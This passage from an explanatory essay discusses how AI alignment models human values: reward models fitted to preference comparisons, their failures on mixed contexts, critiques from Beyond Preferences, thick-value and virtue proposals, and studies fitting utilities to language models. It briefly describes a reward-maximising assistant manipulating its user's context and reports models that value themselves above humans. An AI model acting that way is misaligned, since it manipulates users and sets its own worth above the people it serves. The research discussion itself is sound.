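Yudkowsky and McDowell agree that the short formulas fail, but disagree about whether a long one could succeed. A brain is finite, so a complete description of Ana's would presumably predict whatever she did. McDowell can accept this without agreeing that a long formula would succeed. He grants that a physiological mechanism could give us good scientific grounds for predicting what someone will do. But he imagines a person who writes 1002 and 1004 after 1000, as we expected, while feeling that sheer habit has taken over and that he no longer sees why these are the right numbers. By predicting what he writes, we wouldn't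 learn whether he still understood what he was doing. Similarly, we could use a description of Ana's brain to predict her mistakes along with her better judgements, but we would still have to know what she cared about to tell them apart.

A long formula and a friend's remark also fail in different ways when they leave something out. Someone who took the ten words about Ana literally, and tried to maximise how much she found out about her former patients, would have her search for the woman who had fled her husband. A new colleague who heard the same ten words would not expect that of her, even though nobody had mentioned privacy.

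## What should a model of human values contain?

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots, need a description of people's values that a computer can use. The best-known way to get one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developers fit a scoring function, called a reward model, to these choices, then train the language model to write replies that score highly. This is part of AI alignment, the project of making AI systems reliably act in line with people's values.

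### From choices to scores

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual assumption about how people make such choices. The probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks what she values more. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two replies A and B, scores r in place of utilities, and β set to 1, this gives

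P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and to 95% if A leads by three.

To fit the scores, we choose the ones that make people's actual choices most probable. If people chose A over B 75 times out of 100, the formula has to give 0.75, so r(A) − r(B) must be ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also chose B over C 75 times out of 100, r(A) − r(C) is about 2.2, and the formula predicts that people would choose A over C 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared those two. In practice, a reward model is a neural network that calculates a score from the request and the reply, so it can also score replies that nobody has judged.

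These scores don't measure quite the same thing as utilities. We found Ana's 0.7 for the research post by offering her lotteries. Suppose we had instead asked her many times to choose between two guaranteed jobs, and she had picked the village over the research post 95% of the time and the research post over the clinic 95% of the time. Both differences in score would be ln 19, or about 2.9, which puts the research post halfway between the other two. The formula treats consistent choice as a sign of strong preference, which it often is. But a shopper who always buys a kettle for £9 when the same kettle costs £10 next door needn't care deeply about the pound, even though the difference in scores that best fits her choices is infinite.

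A person's choices don't even show whether she values what she picks more or less than what she rejects. If we reverse the sign of every utility and set β to −1, the formula gives the same probabilities, but it now describes a person who reliably picks what she values less. Nobody would believe this of the shopper, yet Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that generally preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to rule such explanations out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would start by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which is close to David Lewis's principle of charity. So even the simplest reward model relies on assumptions about what people are like, made before observing any of their choices.

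### Leila's two hundred replies

Leila edits a poetry magazine, and both friends and strangers send her their poems. For each weak poem, a program drafts one frank reply and one gentle reply, and Leila picks which to send. She puts honesty first with friends and kindness first with strangers. After two hundred poems, her record looks like this:

| Who sent the poem | Frank reply | Gentle reply | Frank score minus gentle score |
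|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 90 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Strangers | 10 | 90 | −2.2 |
| Everyone together | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the program doesn't record who sent each poem, it can learn only from the bottom row. The best-fitting scores are then equal, so we would conclude that Leila is indifferent between frankness and gentleness, although she has a clear preference nine times out of ten.

Unequal numbers of friends and strangers would make the problem worse. Suppose 150 of the poems came from friends and 50 from strangers, and Leila chose as she did before. She would have sent 135 + 5 = 140 frank replies, which is 70%, so the frank reply would score about 0.85 higher. That suggests a mild general liking for frankness, but Leila strongly prefers it with friends and usually avoids it with strangers. A program that always sent the higher-scoring reply would be frank with every stranger, against her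 wishes in nine cases out of ten.

The same thing happens when the choices come from many people. If half the raters put honesty first and half put kindness first, the pooled scores will be equal, even if no rater is indifferent.

We can fix this by recording who sent each poem and fitting separate scores for friends and strangers. The formula then predicts Leila's choice correctly 90% of the time instead of 50%. Reward models for chatbots can already do some of this, because their input includes the request as well as the reply. They can't use context missing from the request, such as how long the two people have known each other.

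Someone also has to decide which context to record. Recording whether the poet is a friend or a stranger works for Leila, but for another editor the important difference might be whether the poet is a beginner. The axioms don't specify which features make two outcomes different, and the fitting procedure can't determine this either, because it uses whatever labels we give it.

Separate scores also create a new problem. Leila never compared a reply to a friend with a reply to a stranger, so we could add 100 to both friend scores without changing any prediction. This is harmless if the program only picks the better reply to each poem. But if it plans ahead to maximize its total score over a year, each extra poem from a friend would add about 100 to that total. The program would then raise its total by getting friends to send more weak poems, even though the added 100 represents nothing about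 Leila.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as an incentive to manipulate the context. For instance, an assistant might persuade its user to give it easier instructions. They suggest building systems with complete preferences about what to do within each series of contexts, but incomplete preferences between one series and another, so that the system has no steady reason to prefer friends' poems to strangers'. They admit that nobody yet knows how to do this on a large scale, and that it may be unnecessary for programs that do one limited job and stop.

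Even with the right context, we don't know why Leila treats friends and strangers differently. She might say that her friends already know she likes them, so a hard truth won't make them doubt it, while a stranger doesn't know that. We could then guess that she would be gentler with a friend just after a quarrel, and franker with a new contributor as they got to know each other. Another editor might make the same two hundred choices because she wants strangers to admire her and no longer needs to impress her friends. The two editors would have the same scores, as Ana and Ben had the same utilities, but if the magazine started sending replies unsigned, the other editor would probably stop being careful of strangers' feelings, and Leila wouldn't.

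### What preferences leave out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is the fullest statement of the case against relying on such scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their target the preferentist approach, which combines four ideas:

- We can model people as approximately maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- An AI system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
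- An AI system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

Their central objection is that preferences are too thin to represent values. A preference only ranks one option above another. People arrive at preferences by applying what philosophers call "thick" concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. If we don't know which concepts lie behind a preference, as with the two editors, we can't say how it should extend to a new case.

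They also object to treating such concepts as weighted lists of observable features. Judging these concepts takes reasoning: we have to compare a research paper with everything already known in its field to tell whether it is novel, and work out what the person being helped was trying to do to tell whether someone was helpful. Two acts of help may have no visible feature in common.

Another objection is that the value of an action can depend on what happened earlier. Programmers often assume that the value of a course of action is the sum of the rewards at each step. Suppose Leila promises a poet on Monday that she will reply by Friday. How much her reply is worth depends on the promise, but a reward based only on Friday's situation can't take the promise into account unless the description of that situation includes it. A utility function over whole histories avoids this problem. But if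 we allow any such function, we can find one that fits whatever a person did, as we could by relabelling Herb's shares. A useful model of someone's values therefore has to take promises into account and still rule out enough behaviour to make predictions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to expected utility as a standard of rationality because, as we saw with Nora, people with gaps in their preferences can avoid exploitation. For the same reason, they don't think AI systems must have complete preferences. They would prefer a system that respects the gaps in ours. If someone has no preference between two careers, an assistant that scores one slightly higher might keep nudging her towards it.

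Preferences also change. An assistant could try to satisfy the preferences its user would have if she knew more, which works when she is mistaken about a restaurant. It doesn't help when she takes up a new way of life and comes to care about different things, since neither her old nor her new preferences are better informed. For these reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general assistant should follow a standard of what a good assistant does, which the people affected would have to agree on. This seems right for Leila's program, since a good secretary would ask before changing how she treats strangers. But people would disagree about what a good assistant does in hard cases, and we would still need a way to tell a computer what they had agreed on.

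How common is the approach they criticise? Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, looked for an answer in the research literature. The team, which includes several researchers at Google, began with four influential papers and collected 576 later ones that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. At least two of them read each paper and answered a set of questions about it. They report that:

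- 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values
- 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values
- 87% used some form of utility maximisation
- 91% did not say whose values they meant
- 3% gave a "thick" account, set in the life of a particular community

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report that pairs of readers agreed about 85% of the time on average, but the rates in their table average about 70%. Agreement was 84% on whether a paper used utility maximisation and nearly 86% on whether it treated values as preferences, but only 53% on whether an account was thin or thick. The 3% figure is therefore little more than a rough impression.

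The choice of papers also limits what the review can show. Three of the four starting papers are about training systems on human feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same method. The review is good evidence that this line of research rarely discusses what values are, but weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole, and it covers nothing published after 2024. IEAI (2026), a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, states in a brief that most widely used AI systems still rely on the assumption that matching people's preferences also means matching their values.

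Not everyone who uses preferences confuses them with values, though. Smart and colleagues quote OpenAI's paper on training GPT-3 with human feedback, which states that the procedure matches the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's raters and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values. A developer who claims only that has much less to justify.

### Writing down what someone attends to

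If scores leave out reasons, we might try to record the reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages: Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide. To choose one of Leila's replies, a program would first judge each draft separately for honesty and for kindness. It would then combine the two judgements according to who sent the poem, or leave the drafts unranked if Leila has no settled way to combine them. Finally, it would choose a draft that no other draft outranks.

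This keeps honesty and kindness separate, so we can see that Leila values both and that only their priority changes. But most of what her friends know about her belongs in the second stage. If we fill that stage with one weight for friends and another for strangers, we have restated the earlier scores in a more readable form. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the second stage to include her justification for the weights, and they suggest that language models could supply a rough understanding of words such as "kind". They propose this as a research direction and don't test it.

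*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tests another format, which describes a value by what a person pays attention to when she makes a choice that matters to her. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a difficult request and summarises each answer on a card. Leila's card for replying to weak poems might list "whether this person already knows that I like them" and "what they would do differently if they knew the poem was weak". Participants then judge whether moving from one card to another in a given situation would make someone wiser. Their judgements form a network that shows which values people consider wiser in which situations.

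Klingefjord and his colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, one of them about abortion. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and about 89% thought the resulting network was fair, even if others hadn't judged their own value the wisest. Those figures are high for such topics, but they measure what people thought of the process. To learn whether the cards capture someone's character better than scores do, we would have to test which better predicts her choices in new situations. We should also check the cards against her conduct, since people may describe what they would like to attend to instead of what they do attend to. The second editor, for example, probably wouldn't say that she watches for signs of admiration.

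Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Lowe, Klingefjord and others developed the idea in 2025 under the name "thick models of value". They criticise plain text as well as utility functions. An instruction such as "be kind" is easy to read, but it doesn't specify what counts as kindness or let us distinguish a lasting value from a slogan or a passing wish. They want a format with enough structure for people and machines to check whether a new judgement follows from a value someone holds. With such a format, we could tell whether Leila's sharp reply to a stranger was an exception she would defend or a lapse on a bad afternoon.

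Ruth Chang thinks AI systems should be able to recognise when two options are on a par, and should then leave the choice to the person, who decides by committing herself to one of them. If a poem came from someone who was halfway to being a friend, the program could show Leila both drafts and wait for her to choose.

For this to work, the program has to recognise hard choices, and an even split in the data isn't enough to identify one. Leila's hundred frank and hundred gentle replies could come from indifference, from a gap in her preferences, or from two strong preferences that we have mixed together. We could sort the replies by sender to check for mixed preferences. To tell a gap from indifference, we could improve the frank draft slightly and see whether she now nearly always chooses it, as we did with Nora's salary. Without these checks, the program would ask Leila to think hard about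 replies she finds easy.

### What a single number does well

Scores are still used despite this criticism, partly because the program has to choose a draft to send. It can assess honesty and kindness separately, but to choose a draft it must either rank the two or ask Leila, who won't want to be asked two hundred times. A single score makes the ranking automatic. It is also easy to learn, because people can say which of two replies is better much faster than they can explain what they value.

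Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and would give no guidance in new situations, while reward functions are useful because engineers design them to be compact. They also think a single score is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or speed against comfort. A rater's judgment that one reply follows the instructions better than another doesn't show what matters most in her life, but the developers may not need to know that.

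Some utility functions are hard to use, however. Suppose a planner values a road network only if a driver can visit every town on it within a certain distance. With many towns, nobody knows a quick way to check whether a network meets that condition. The economist Modibo Camara has shown that for a large class of utility functions, no practical procedure could find choices that obey the axioms. So scores are convenient when the function behind them is simple, but a simple function is more likely to leave something out.

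Defenders can add that scores can be corrected. When strangers complain about Leila's frank replies, we can collect more of her choices, label the senders and fit the scores again. We can also measure whether the new scores predict her choices better, which is harder to do with a paragraph about her values. The argument is strong if somebody notices the mistake and the harm is small. It is weaker for a program that acts on its own for weeks, because Leila might learn of the problem only after many strangers had stopped writing to her.

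Leila can't do much with a score of 0.85, but if she reads on a card that she wants strangers to admire her, she can object at once. Her program would probably do best to use scores for ordinary replies and keep a description of her reasons alongside them. When the two conflict, the program could ask her which is wrong.

### Promoting honesty honestly

Some people object to treating values as goals at all. Peli Grietzer argues in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* that rational people align their actions with practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes actions, habits and standards for judging actions, and good work within it tends to lead to more good work. Grietzer sums up the attitude of someone committed to a practice as "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician tries to help mathematics flourish by doing good mathematics, not by bribing journal editors.

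Grietzer's main example is an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao lists many ways mathematics can be good, such as elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems. He observes that good work of one kind tends to lead to good work of the other kinds. Grietzer thinks this ability to lead to further good work is part of what makes mathematics excellent. He therefore thinks it is misguided to ask, as a planner who thinks in terms of goals would, whether Tao values excellent mathematics for itself or for the theorems it leads to.

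This is why Grietzer sees a "type mismatch" between human practices and the utility functions of an agent that simply maximises something. Suppose we told such an agent to maximise excellence in philosophy, and rated Aristotle very highly. Should it fill the universe with copies of ancient Athens, each producing its own Aristotle? If not, should it count repeated work for less, or longer traditions for more? Grietzer thinks these questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher never has to ask them, because she only needs to decide what to contribute to her own tradition.

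Despite the mismatch, Grietzer accepts in a footnote that we may still be able to describe such deliberation as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking function. He sketches one, which also appears in an earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*. It is the sum of two parts, one that depends on how honest, say, the present action is, and one that depends on how much honesty the agent can expect from its future actions. Both parts have an upper limit, and the limit for the future is lower.

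Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which the present part can't exceed 10 and the future part can't exceed 3:

| Action | Present honesty | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a full and honest report | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Lie now to secure a century of honesty | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Give a slightly less open report that greatly helps future honesty | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The agent makes the small sacrifice but refuses to tell the lie, no matter how much future honesty the lie would bring about. The polite guest reasoned in much the same way about the last apple.

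The formula is short, but it is hard to rate how honest an action is, and a commenter on the earlier post complained that this made the definition circular. It would be circular if honesty meant only "whatever promotes honesty". But people can learn to recognise honest actions from examples, as children learn to recognise cruel ones, and then ask separately whether those actions promote more honesty.

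Grietzer thinks practices like these are natural for both people and machines to learn. Training strengthens whatever leads to success, so if honest actions make later honest actions easier and more successful, training will tend to strengthen honesty as a whole. An agent that promotes a goal by any means risks strengthening the wrong habits. He imagines a democratic government that founds a secret police force to hunt for enemies of democracy and raises the force's budget whenever it reports finding one. The force may in time become a greater threat to democracy than the people it hunts.

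The argument has a gap here, because bad practices can promote themselves too. An act of revenge usually provokes another, and people in a feud learn to keep feuding. Grietzer mentions in passing that some forms of "anti-excellence" promote themselves. Self-promotion may help explain why a value is easy to learn and hard to lose, but we need some other reason to think the value is worth having.

He also raises the problem of where a practice ends. A mathematician is presumably doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, but perhaps not when she takes a bus to the office. The same question arises for an AI mathematician that uses up the Earth's resources to build more computers for its proofs. Grietzer hopes to rule out such behavior with virtues that apply to every activity, such as kindness and honesty. He gives conditions that a training method would have to meet, but no experiment. One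 condition is that the system must be able to keep improving the virtue alongside any ability that an effective system needs.

*Aligning to Virtues*, a forum post from 2026, similarly proposes training AI systems to have virtues such as integrity, kindness and dutifulness. It gives the example that someone can obey a rule against lying and still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure others understand her correctly. The post also claims that people agree more about virtues than about most other values. Several commenters doubt this. One asks whom the dutiful system would owe its duty to, and another thinks people agree on the words but disagree enormously about how to apply them.

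A third criticism is that we want good results more than an admirable character. One commenter would rather have a system that thinks hard about consequences in charge of air safety than one that is merely honest and fair. Another replies that a powerful system with the sole aim of preventing crashes would destroy every aeroplane. Each is right to reject the extreme version of the other's view. A kind person takes consequences seriously, and anyone who looked after air safety out of kindness would want passengers to be able to go on holiday as well as survive. The post concedes that virtues leave a system more freedom in how it decides, so developers would find it harder to tell whether their training had worked.

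### Do language models have preferences of their own?

Researchers have also fitted utilities to the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. There were 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a procedure that picked the most informative ones.

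Because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first, they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then assumed that each event's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². If two events vary independently, the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For example, if x has an average one point higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

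Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their preferences were less often circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three events formed a circle, compared with the quarter expected if a model decided each pair by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Some of the values they report are alarming, including cases in which a model values itself above human beings. They also found that retraining a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly reduced its political bias.

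Mazeika and colleagues use "coherent" to mean only that preferences are complete and transitive, which is less than the four axioms require. Even completeness is hard to test with forced choices, because someone like Nora, who has no preference between two careers, would still have to answer "A" or "B". When the answers from both orders are combined, a model that always answers "A" will look indifferent, because it chooses each event half the time. A model with strong preferences will look indifferent too if those preferences depend on how the question is put, as Leila's depended on who had sent the poem.

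In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that language models' answers to questions about cultural values changed with the format of the questions. This doesn't refute the finding about circles, since a model could rank events transitively in every format and still rank them differently in each. But it would be misleading to say that such a model has a single set of utilities.

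In their 2026 review, Smart and colleagues raise a different doubt by asking whether we should be surprised that these models behave like utility maximisers, when developers train them with methods based on maximising a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues had already warned against confusing the reward model used in training with the language model's own values. Training a chatbot to write replies that score well doesn't guarantee that its answers about parrots and property rights will fall into a consistent order. We could test whether that training explains the behaviour by comparing the same model before and after it.

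The lack of circular preferences also has a more ordinary explanation. Most people would rank many events in the same order, from wonderful to terrible. A model that had learned from its training text roughly how good people think each event is, and answered accordingly, would rarely contradict itself. It would be good at predicting human opinion, but we would have no reason yet to say that it cared about anything. This explanation fits the alarming answers less well, unless they come from stories about machines that value themselves above people.

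In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) examined language models' answers and internal activity to test whether the models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic good. They found that some models often conflate the three, which is a reason to be careful about what the single scale represents. If a model rated a sentence as more grammatical because it described a good deed, for example, its scores would mix things that people easily keep apart. Its fitted utilities might then be transitive but not correspond to any concern we could recognise.

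We could test whether the utilities express a character in the same way we would test a person. If a model writes that it would give up a lot to protect animals, we can check whether it mentions animals when asked to plan a new road, and whether it still does a month later and in another language. Language models make this harder because they can write as a miser one minute and a saint the next, and each voice may have its own utilities. Concern for animals that appeared in the road plan unprompted and persisted in every voice would be much better evidence of a character than a consistent ranking of 500 events.
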